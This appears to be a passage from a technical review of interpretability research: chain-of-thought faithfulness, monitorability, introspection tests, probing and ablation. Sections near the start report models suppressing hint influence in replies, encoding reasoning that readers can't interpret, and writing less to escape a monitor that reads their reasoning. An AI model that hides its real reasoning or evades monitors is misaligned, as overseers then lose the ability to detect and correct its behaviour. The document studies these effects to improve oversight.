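Even when a chain of thought leaves out a hint, the model may still use the rest of what it wrote. Researchers can check this by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues, whose experiments Young summarises, cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

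Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply, this time counting only keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Part of the gap may arise more simply, because the instructions asked the model to select exactly one answer and a short reply has little room for an explanation. But a user who sees only the reply will miss most of the acknowledgements.

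### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Defenders of chain of thought reply that hints are an unusually easy case. Copying a suggested letter takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. But a model computes each token with a fixed number of layers. If a hard problem requires more successive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Its chain of thought then works like scratch paper in a long multiplication, and a reader can see steps that the model needed. According to Young, Baker and colleagues make a related argument that a chain of thought can be very useful for detecting bad behaviour even if it does not match the internal computation exactly.

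This reply works only if the model can't do the task without writing and the words mean what they appear to mean, and neither is guaranteed. Roger and Greenblatt, also cited by Young, showed that models can encode reasoning steps in text in a way human readers can't interpret. Researchers can test whether a model needs to write by preventing it from writing and seeing whether it still succeeds.

The newest models are better than their predecessors at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable of this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with written reasoning switched off, could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate number and so leave no room to do the working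 elsewhere. Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI also measured *monitorability*, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can infer what the first one did. Astra performed a task, and the monitor answered a question about it after reading the chain of thought alone, the actions and final output alone, or everything. Some questions were a version of the hint test and asked whether a change in the situation, such as an added hint, affected the answer. Others asked which steps Astra took in a problem with few valid solutions, or whether Astra tried to cheat on a coding task.

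The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 50% of the honest work would score 0.45, and one that flags everything would score 0.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when both models reasoned at length, and largely closed in three of the test environments.

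It remained in two other tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that came with a patient's opinion. In both, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. Length can't explain this fault, which the hint test was designed to catch. In the health test, however, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better on Astra. A chain of thought therefore doesn't always disclose more about what influenced a reply than the reply itself does, although it did in Young's experiments.

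OpenAI found that Astra was also better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less, and it then sometimes escaped detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The defence of chain of thought therefore still holds for tasks that Astra can't do without writing out its reasoning, but there are fewer such tasks than for earlier models. If a model could have taken a step without writing it down, the step's absence from the chain of thought is weak evidence that the model didn't take it.

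### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model can describe itself correctly without any special knowledge of itself. It may have read about similar models during training or made a sensible guess that would be true of almost any model. To rule out these explanations, researchers ask a second model to describe the first.

In the usual design, models A and B both learn to predict A's answers to a set of questions from the same records, then predict what A will do on new questions. If A does better than B, it seems to have some information about itself that the records don't contain. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reviews the results. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way predicted their own behavior better than other models could predict it. Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model needs far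 less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model.

Other results are negative. Song and colleagues (2025) asked models for judgements about language and compared each model's reports with its own behaviour and with that of other models. A model's reports matched its own behaviour best, but the similarity between models explained most of this advantage. Two nearly identical models will tend to predict each other well even though neither has access to the other's internal states. A fair test therefore compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those made by a very similar model. If other models predict its behaviour steadily better the more they resemble it, and its own predictions are no better than this trend would suggest, the result is not evidence of self-knowledge.

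In a second paper, Song and colleagues argue that introspection requires privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that others lack. They consider a model's reports about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. A model might correctly infer from the erratic text it has just written that its temperature is high. The setting helped cause that report, but anyone else could have inferred the same from the text.

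Even a clear advantage in self-prediction would be weak evidence about how a model works. The easiest way for a model to predict its own answer may be to work out the answer silently and report it. It could then correctly predict its answer to 47 + 36 without being able to report whether it carries the 1 when it adds.

### Planting a concept

A model's report about its present internal state is hard to check because researchers don't usually know what the state is. The injected-concept test avoids this problem by creating the state. Researchers find an activation pattern associated with a concept, for example by comparing activations on text about the sea with activations on other text. They add this pattern to the residual stream while the model processes an unrelated prompt, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large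 Language Models* (Lindsey, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

The test must measure both how often the model detects an injected concept and how often it claims to detect one when the researchers have injected nothing. A model that reports a concept in 30 of 100 runs with an injection and in 28 of 100 runs without one has detected almost nothing. With no false alarms, the same 30 detections would be impressive, although the model would still have missed most of the injections.

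A model can name an injected concept without noticing the injection, because adding a pattern for the sea makes words about the sea more likely either way. The evidence is stronger if the model says that something is unusual before it writes any related word, because it can't have inferred this from its own text. An injection might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so researchers should ask some unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

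If a model correctly reported a pattern injected into its internal states, this would show that some of its reports depend on some of those states. It would not show that the model can report the states it normally uses to solve a problem, because an injected pattern may be stronger or more isolated than any that arises by itself. It also would not show which representations normally affect the model's reports about itself.

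### A common source for the decision and the report

Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are accurate and that also arise from the process they describe. To study this, they needed a model whose reasons for its decisions were known, so they trained the reasons into it. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between things of one type, such as hotels or washing machines. Each character has five random weights from −100 to 100, one for each attribute of the thing. The value of an option $x$ to a character is

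$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, $x_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values it can take. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −50. Machine A is quieter than machine B by 30% of the range and dearer by 40% of the range, and they are otherwise the same. A gains 30 points for being quiet and loses 20 for its price, so the character picks A.

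The researchers fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to make such choices, but never showed them the weights or trained them to state any. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The model could not guess the weights by common sense, because they were random, and it could not infer them from its earlier choices, because it could not see those choices. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights that best explained the model's choices and correlated them with the weights it reported. They call this correlation "faithfulness", but it only measures how well the reports match the model's behaviour and does not yet test whether they match the process behind it.

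In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accurate reports emerged much later than good decisions. In a copy saved early in training, the weights estimated from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. For a good part of its training, the model based its decisions on weights it could not state, though it later became able to state them without anyone training it to.

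The delay did not appear in every model. In Google's Gemma-4, either choosing and reporting improved together or the reports stayed poor. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose well but not to report their weights. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, their reports became negatively correlated with their choices, which nobody has explained. The early dip in the 32-billion-parameter model was also much smaller when the model could write out its reasoning first.

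Atkinson and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model. Fine-tuning had only added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to each layer, and the researchers removed these adapters layer by layer. The results suggested that the later copy held the preferences five or six layers earlier than the early copy did. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the layers that produce the description to use it.

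An experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers supports this idea. The model's reports of its weights were poor when the researchers trained all the layers, and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never produced reports as accurate as those.

If a report comes from the same source as a decision, the same parts of the model should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of small adapters, each trained on one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the early copy and gave inaccurate reports, while the other was added to the later copy and gave accurate ones. The researchers turned each adapter up gradually from off to on and used integrated gradients to score its parts, rather than the parts of an input, once for decisions and once for reports. They then measured the similarity between the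 two sets of scores, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

An intervention gave results consistent with the scores. The researchers kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

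This is good evidence that decisions and reports share more causes in the accurate group. It is weaker evidence that these shared causes make the reports accurate, because every accurate model was built on the later copy and every inaccurate one on the early copy, and the two copies may differ in other ways. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early copy, similarity and accuracy were only weakly related (correlation 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

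The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't yet determine whether a particular model is introspecting. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

### What should corroborate a model's account

How researchers can check a model's account of its reasoning depends on when the model gives it. If a model writes "carry the 1" before answering 83, researchers can change that line to "carry 0" and let the model continue. An answer of 73 would show that the model uses the carry it wrote. If the model also fails at such sums when it can't write out its steps, the written carry is probably necessary. These results would support a claim about the written steps, but the model could still produce each step in many different ways. To find out whether the account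 leaves anything out, researchers have to introduce a possible cause and check whether the text mentions it, as the hint test does. They can do this only for causes they think of.

An explanation that a model gives after its answer is best treated as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it as they would an attribution score, by changing the part of the input it mentions and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer does change, that supports the claim that it is sensitive to that part of the input, but it can't confirm an account of the algorithm, such as Claude's description of carrying.

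Researchers testing a model's report about an internal state need to measure that state separately and show that the report changes when the state does and stays the same when it doesn't. They should also show that another model given the same text can't report the state as accurately.

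## Testing what information an internal state contains

Researchers usually measure an internal state separately from the model's reports by using a probe, such as the small classifiers that Yan trained to detect a carry. A high probe score supports a presence claim only if researchers can rule out several other explanations for the score.

### How to train and test a probe

Researchers first choose a property with a known value for every input, such as whether a sum involves a carry. Then they pick a layer and a token position. In models like Llama-3-8B, the state at each token can reflect only that token and earlier ones, so in 47 + 36, no internal state at 47 can reflect whether there is a carry.

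Next, they run the model on many inputs, save the activation $h$ from the chosen place each time, and train a classifier to predict the property from it. The most common choice is a linear probe:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present, $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $w\cdot h$ is the weighted sum of those numbers, and $b$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ and leaves the model itself unchanged.

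The researchers then test the probe on new cases. Splitting the cases at random often makes this test too easy. If 47 + 36 is in the training set and 36 + 47 is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the numbers. It is safer to hold out whole groups of related cases, such as every problem built from the same two numbers. Researchers should also choose the layer without using the test cases, because the best test score from 30 layers will be high partly by luck.

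Most studies report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a random case with the property a higher score than a random case without it. If a probe gives scores of 7 and 5 to two sums that involve a carry, and 6 and 2 to two that don't, the sum with a carry scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change it. Accuracy also depends on the threshold above which a score counts as a yes.

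Finally, researchers give the same task to classifiers that don't receive the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes for unsafe prompts with classifiers of the same type that receive only word counts, short runs of characters or prompt length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests before the model starts writing it. The probe has an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The probe clearly uses more information than length, although a classifier that received the words of the prompt would be a stronger baseline.

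### Probes that learn the task themselves

If an activation still contains the numbers 47 and 36, a powerful enough probe can learn to add them itself. The probe may then predict the sum accurately even if the model has not computed it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that sort each word into one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

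*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A low value means the probe could have reached much of its accuracy on the real task by memorising.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
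| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On the real task, the first three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large network can memorise random labels nearly as well as it learns real ones. The last row complicates comparisons between layers. Parts of speech can be predicted slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

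Selectivity depends on how researchers design the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is then the best strategy for the control task, which makes it relatively trivial and unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures roughly how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe adds to the total, so researchers don't need to tune its size by hand.

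A control also has to account for the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a chain of thought will help a model answer when researchers patch them in. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average lead in AUC of 0.284 for the Llama model tested and 0.263 for the Qwen model.

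A probe can be highly selective because it detects something correlated with the property being tested, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that the representation encodes that property than Barez and colleagues take it to be. For example, a probe for correct code that actually detects short prompts could still do much better on the real labels than on random ones. Control tasks therefore don't replace baselines that use the text.

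### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. They used 600 arguments, made from 30 logical structures in 20 topics each. Each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation.

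The model answered YES all 1,200 times. Half of the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50%. These answers alone are no evidence that the model could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and picked layer 18 every time. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%.

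The text-only baselines did much worse than the probe. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder gave 0.642. On 73 invalid conclusions built from almost the same words as the valid ones, the probe still reached 0.897. The probe's AUC stayed at or below 0.60 through layer 4 and rose to about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the model computes the relevant information between those layers.

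That information is only partly about logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with the premises included. Many invalid conclusions must therefore look implausible even without the premises. Conclusions in which two participants had swapped roles provide better evidence of logical information. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model must have combined the conclusion with the premises.

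The researchers next looked for the point at which this information was lost. When the model may choose only between YES and NO, its answer depends on one number, the logit margin:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES if the margin $m$ is above zero. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones, giving an AUC of 0.887 without any probe or training. But all 1,200 margins were positive, so the model answered YES every time. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

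Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.8 and 3.2 and two invalid ones have margins of 2.6 and 2.1. The margins rank the conclusions perfectly, but the model answers YES to all four because every margin is above zero. A threshold of 2.9 would make all four answers right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on 29 structures at a time, which gave about 2.93, and applied it to the structure left out. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. They got the same accuracy without labelled examples by setting the threshold at the median margin, since they knew that half of the conclusions were valid.

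Worked examples had almost the same effect. With four in the prompt, the average margin moved to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.79). A user with no access to activations or logits could therefore have uncovered most of this ability with a better prompt. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

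The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models, from 0.076 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 for the 8-billion one. The 8-billion model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 replies, which limited its accuracy to 84.8%. Applying a threshold to its margins instead of using its replies gave 94.2% accuracy.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

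Villuri and colleagues turn this comparison into a diagnosis for models whose answers carry no information about the property.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to internal states |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that these tests can find |

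Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, and the gap of 0.076 between probe and margin is the part that is concealed.

A second task tested whether the method could also identify when information was absent. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone does not reveal the answer. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the diagnosis was "absent". This diagnosis covers only information that a linear probe can detect. With two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. The model had apparently worked out part of the solution, and some of that was not reflected in its answer.

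The scheme doesn't cover every failure. Villuri and colleagues also asked for arbitrary symbols instead of YES and NO, with "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. It almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, so changing the threshold can't fix the problem.

### Hidden factual knowledge

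Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a larger gap between internal states and outputs. They asked three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, about 1,700 questions on people's spouses and on who made a product, released a record or wrote a book. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

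$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

This measure is closely related to an AUC for a single question. *External* knowledge is measured with scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. *Internal* knowledge is measured with a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external score does.

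Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
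| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

On its own, the model would usually answer "BMW". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, although it rates every answer as more likely wrong than right.

The probe measured more knowledge than any external score did, for every model and every type of question. The internal score was on average 40% higher than the external score, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1% and never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

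A badly placed threshold can't explain this result, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and raising all their scores equally would leave it unchanged. The size of the gap does depend heavily on the choice of external score. P(True) beat the other two throughout, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) did well on that model. The definition of hidden knowledge covers every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three, so a better one might narrow the gap further.

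### How much of the gap needs internal access

The comparison also favored the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 questions with marked answers, whereas the external scores came straight from the model. The probe may have learned patterns common to correct answers, including some visible in the answers themselves. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same examples but given only the answers and the output probabilities.

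Villuri and colleagues show how well a classifier can predict correctness from visible features of an answer alone. They had models write their own conclusions instead of judging given ones, and trained probes to predict which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.818 under strict marking. A classifier that used just ten visible features, such as the answer's length and whether it was complete, had an AUC of 0.947. The models often failed by writing fragments, which made those wrong answers easy to recognize. Gekhman and colleagues' answers were short names, which offer fewer such clues, so the gap they found may well remain under a similar check.

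*Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests another comparison, between probes trained on different models' states. Some of the information a probe detects may be public, such as the topic of a question, which any model that processes the question could represent. Some may be private, such as whether this particular model has retrieved the fact. To separate the two, researchers can train one probe on the model's own states and another on a different model's states, then have both predict whether the first model will answer correctly. If the second probe is as accurate as the first, the result is not evidence of private information. Fair tests of self-prediction compare models in the same way.

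So detecting a gap between a probe and a model's answers requires internal access only if the probe also outperforms predictions made from the output probabilities, the visible text and other models' states. On the logic task, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 to 0.076 higher than that of the output probabilities. The advantage appears larger for factual questions, but nobody has yet shown how much of the 40% gap would remain after all three comparisons.

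### How post-training changes the readout

Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how its answers draw on what it represents, called the readout. The study compared six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters before and after post-training. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts.

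Laubrock reports the results as d′, a transformation of the AUC. The median probe's d′ corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83 on the chat messages, 0.97 on the newspaper texts and more than 0.99 on the summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, with an AUC of about 0.89 on the chat messages. The models' states therefore contain information about authorship, but such information can also be found in the text without access to the models' internals.

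The models made little use of this information in their answers. Many gave the same answer to nearly every text, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic task, but here the margins often separated human texts from AI texts no better than chance, or worse. On the newspaper texts, the margins of Qwen3-8B had an AUC of about 0.40 before post-training and 0.24 after, so the model leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Laubrock points out that a misplaced threshold can't produce this, because it would shift the preference for every text by the same amount. Villuri and colleagues' main diagnosis therefore doesn't explain such cases.

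A reversed ranking also doesn't prove that the model classified the texts correctly internally and then gave the opposite answer, because the signs of AI writing differ between kinds of text. A model that judges all texts by the same signs could be right about one kind and systematically wrong about another. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper texts to the chat messages, the probes also ranked the messages in the wrong order in the two families tested.

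On average, post-training made the answers less sensitive to authorship, enough to lower an AUC of 0.50 to about 0.40. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a model and its earlier version on the same prompt. The size of the change varied a lot with the prompt's wording, and sensitivity fell with all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

Post-training had the opposite effect on another kind of judgement. Laubrock used public data to test how models judge the truth of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in every base model, but the base models' own answers had an AUC of only about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and about 0.27 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the AUC was above 0.99 for both.

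In a further test, Laubrock trained probes on simple statements without "not", which they classified well, and then applied them to the negated statements. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probes put most of the negated statements in the wrong order. They had apparently gone wrong by learning to detect whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence contains no negation. Testing them only on simple statements might have led a researcher to mistake them for truth detectors.

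Laubrock swapped internal states between versions of the same model to find where post-training makes the difference. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had an AUC of about 0.62 before fine-tuning and 0.49 after it. At layer 16 of 32, giving the fine-tuned version the earlier version's states for the text left the AUC at about 0.47, while giving it the earlier states for the question after the text raised the AUC to 0.61. By the middle of the network, the change was in the states that follow the text and lead to the answer. In lower layers, the states for the text also carried part of the change in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

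In a final experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgements about who wrote news articles. When the labels were correct, the model's answers on the separate newspaper texts had an AUC of about 0.94, compared with 0.48 when the labels were random. On the chat messages, training on the correct labels lowered the AUC to 0.34, although probes still detected authorship in the internal states about as well as before. A small amount of training had changed which cues the model used in its answers, and cues that were valid for news led to wrong answers about chat. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary post-training lowers sensitivity for the same reason, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the drop in sensitivity.

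### A probe that did worse than the text

Laubrock's probes did roughly as well as a classifier working from the text. In *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a probe did far worse than such a classifier. Sion tested whether a model that chooses between two paths represents where the rejected path would have led. He gave Google's Gemma-4-31B sets of rules in which actions A and B each start a separate chain of states that ends in a reward, and the model had to choose an action. Sion then applied a probe to the activation just before the answer to try to identify which of six candidate states came second on the rejected path.

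Sion tested the probe on 293 pairs of worlds that differed in the rejected path and counted a success only if the probe was right in both. Guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded 2.0% of the time, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, with no access to activations, succeeded 19.5% of the time. Sion had fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance, and the probe did not meet the criterion.

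This failure reflects the probe's limits more than Gemma's. The probe compared the activation with a fixed, out-of-context vector for each candidate's name. In follow-up tests, it couldn't reliably identify even states on the chosen path whose names appeared in the prompt. When Sion instead used vectors taken from where the names appeared in the prompt, the score rose to 0.688 on the development data.

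Another reason the higher score was hard to interpret was that only two states existed at the relevant depth, one on each path. A decoder that first identified the chosen path's state and then picked the other one scored 0.818. A probe could therefore find the rejected state by elimination, without any information specific to the rejected path.

Sion then designed pairs of worlds in which the rejected path could continue in two ways, only one of which led to a reward. The rewarded continuation was different in each world. The model's choice and the vectors for both candidates were identical across each pair, so a decoder that used only those would give the same answer for both worlds and be right exactly half the time.

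In the first round, the probe scored 0.479 on the rejected path, about chance. But it identified the first state on the chosen path only 39.9% of the time, below the 80% that Sion had required as a check that the probe worked. Sion therefore classed the result as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the probe passed this check at 88.6% and identified the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. On the rejected path it scored 52.1%, still not reliably better than chance (p = 0.18).

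This result is better evidence than the first failure, because the same kind of probe could now read similar information about the chosen path. It is still exploratory and applies to one order of the rules. When the rules that differed came before the candidates' names in the prompt, accuracy on the rejected path was 70.3%.

### What a success or a failure justifies

If a probe succeeds on held-out groups and beats suitable controls, a classifier of that type can read the property from that layer and position. If the probe also beats the text-only baselines, the model has probably done some of the processing needed to extract the property. Researchers should still test the probe on cases where the property differs from its likely substitutes. For example, negated statements separated truth from a match between city and country. None of these tests supports a claim that the model uses the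 information, which requires an intervention such as removing it.

A failed probe shows that one classifier, trained on a given amount of data, did not find the property in one place. The information may be somewhere else, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The failure is evidence of absence only to the extent that the same probe can detect comparable information that is known to be there.

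A state can still affect a model's output when several decoders fail to find the relevant information in it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments by Nadaf with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though three different decoders, including a two-layer probe, all failed to find the answer.

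## Testing whether the model uses that information

An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use for its answer. The information may be left over from an earlier layer that used it, or it may be correlated with something the model does use. Probing can't distinguish these cases from real use, so researchers have to intervene.

### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They first trained a linear probe to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech. The probe relies on certain directions in the activation, so they removed whatever the activation contained along those directions. For a single direction $w$, this means replacing the activation $h$ with

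$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The weighted sum $w\cdot h'$ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer tell the words apart. Because another probe might find the property in other directions, the researchers trained a new one, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed what was left of the activation to BERT's final step and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

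| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

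A probe could read all four properties, but removing information about phrase boundaries did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing a property.

These figures come from BERT's last layer, in a set-up where BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the words were hidden, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% after removing information about where phrases start and to 56.2% after removing information about where they end. Removing this information from the middle layers had the largest effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in the middle of the network, and a probe can still find them after they have stopped mattering.

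The comparison with random directions is essential because removing any directions can lower accuracy. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure removed 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and accuracy fell to 7%. But removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12%, so most of that drop is not evidence about grammar. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This fully restored accuracy for part of speech but raised it to only 74% for grammatical relations, so in that case the procedure had also removed other useful information.

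The method removes only information that a linear probe can read. When the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers apparently rebuilt the property from what remained. A small effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't need the property.

### Ablation, patching and steering

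Amnesic probing is a form of *ablation*, which means removing the contribution of some part of a model. Researchers choose a component or direction, overwrite its activation during a run and let the rest of the model continue. The replacement can be zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from another input (called resampling). If the output changes, then the output depends in some way on the activation they overwrote.

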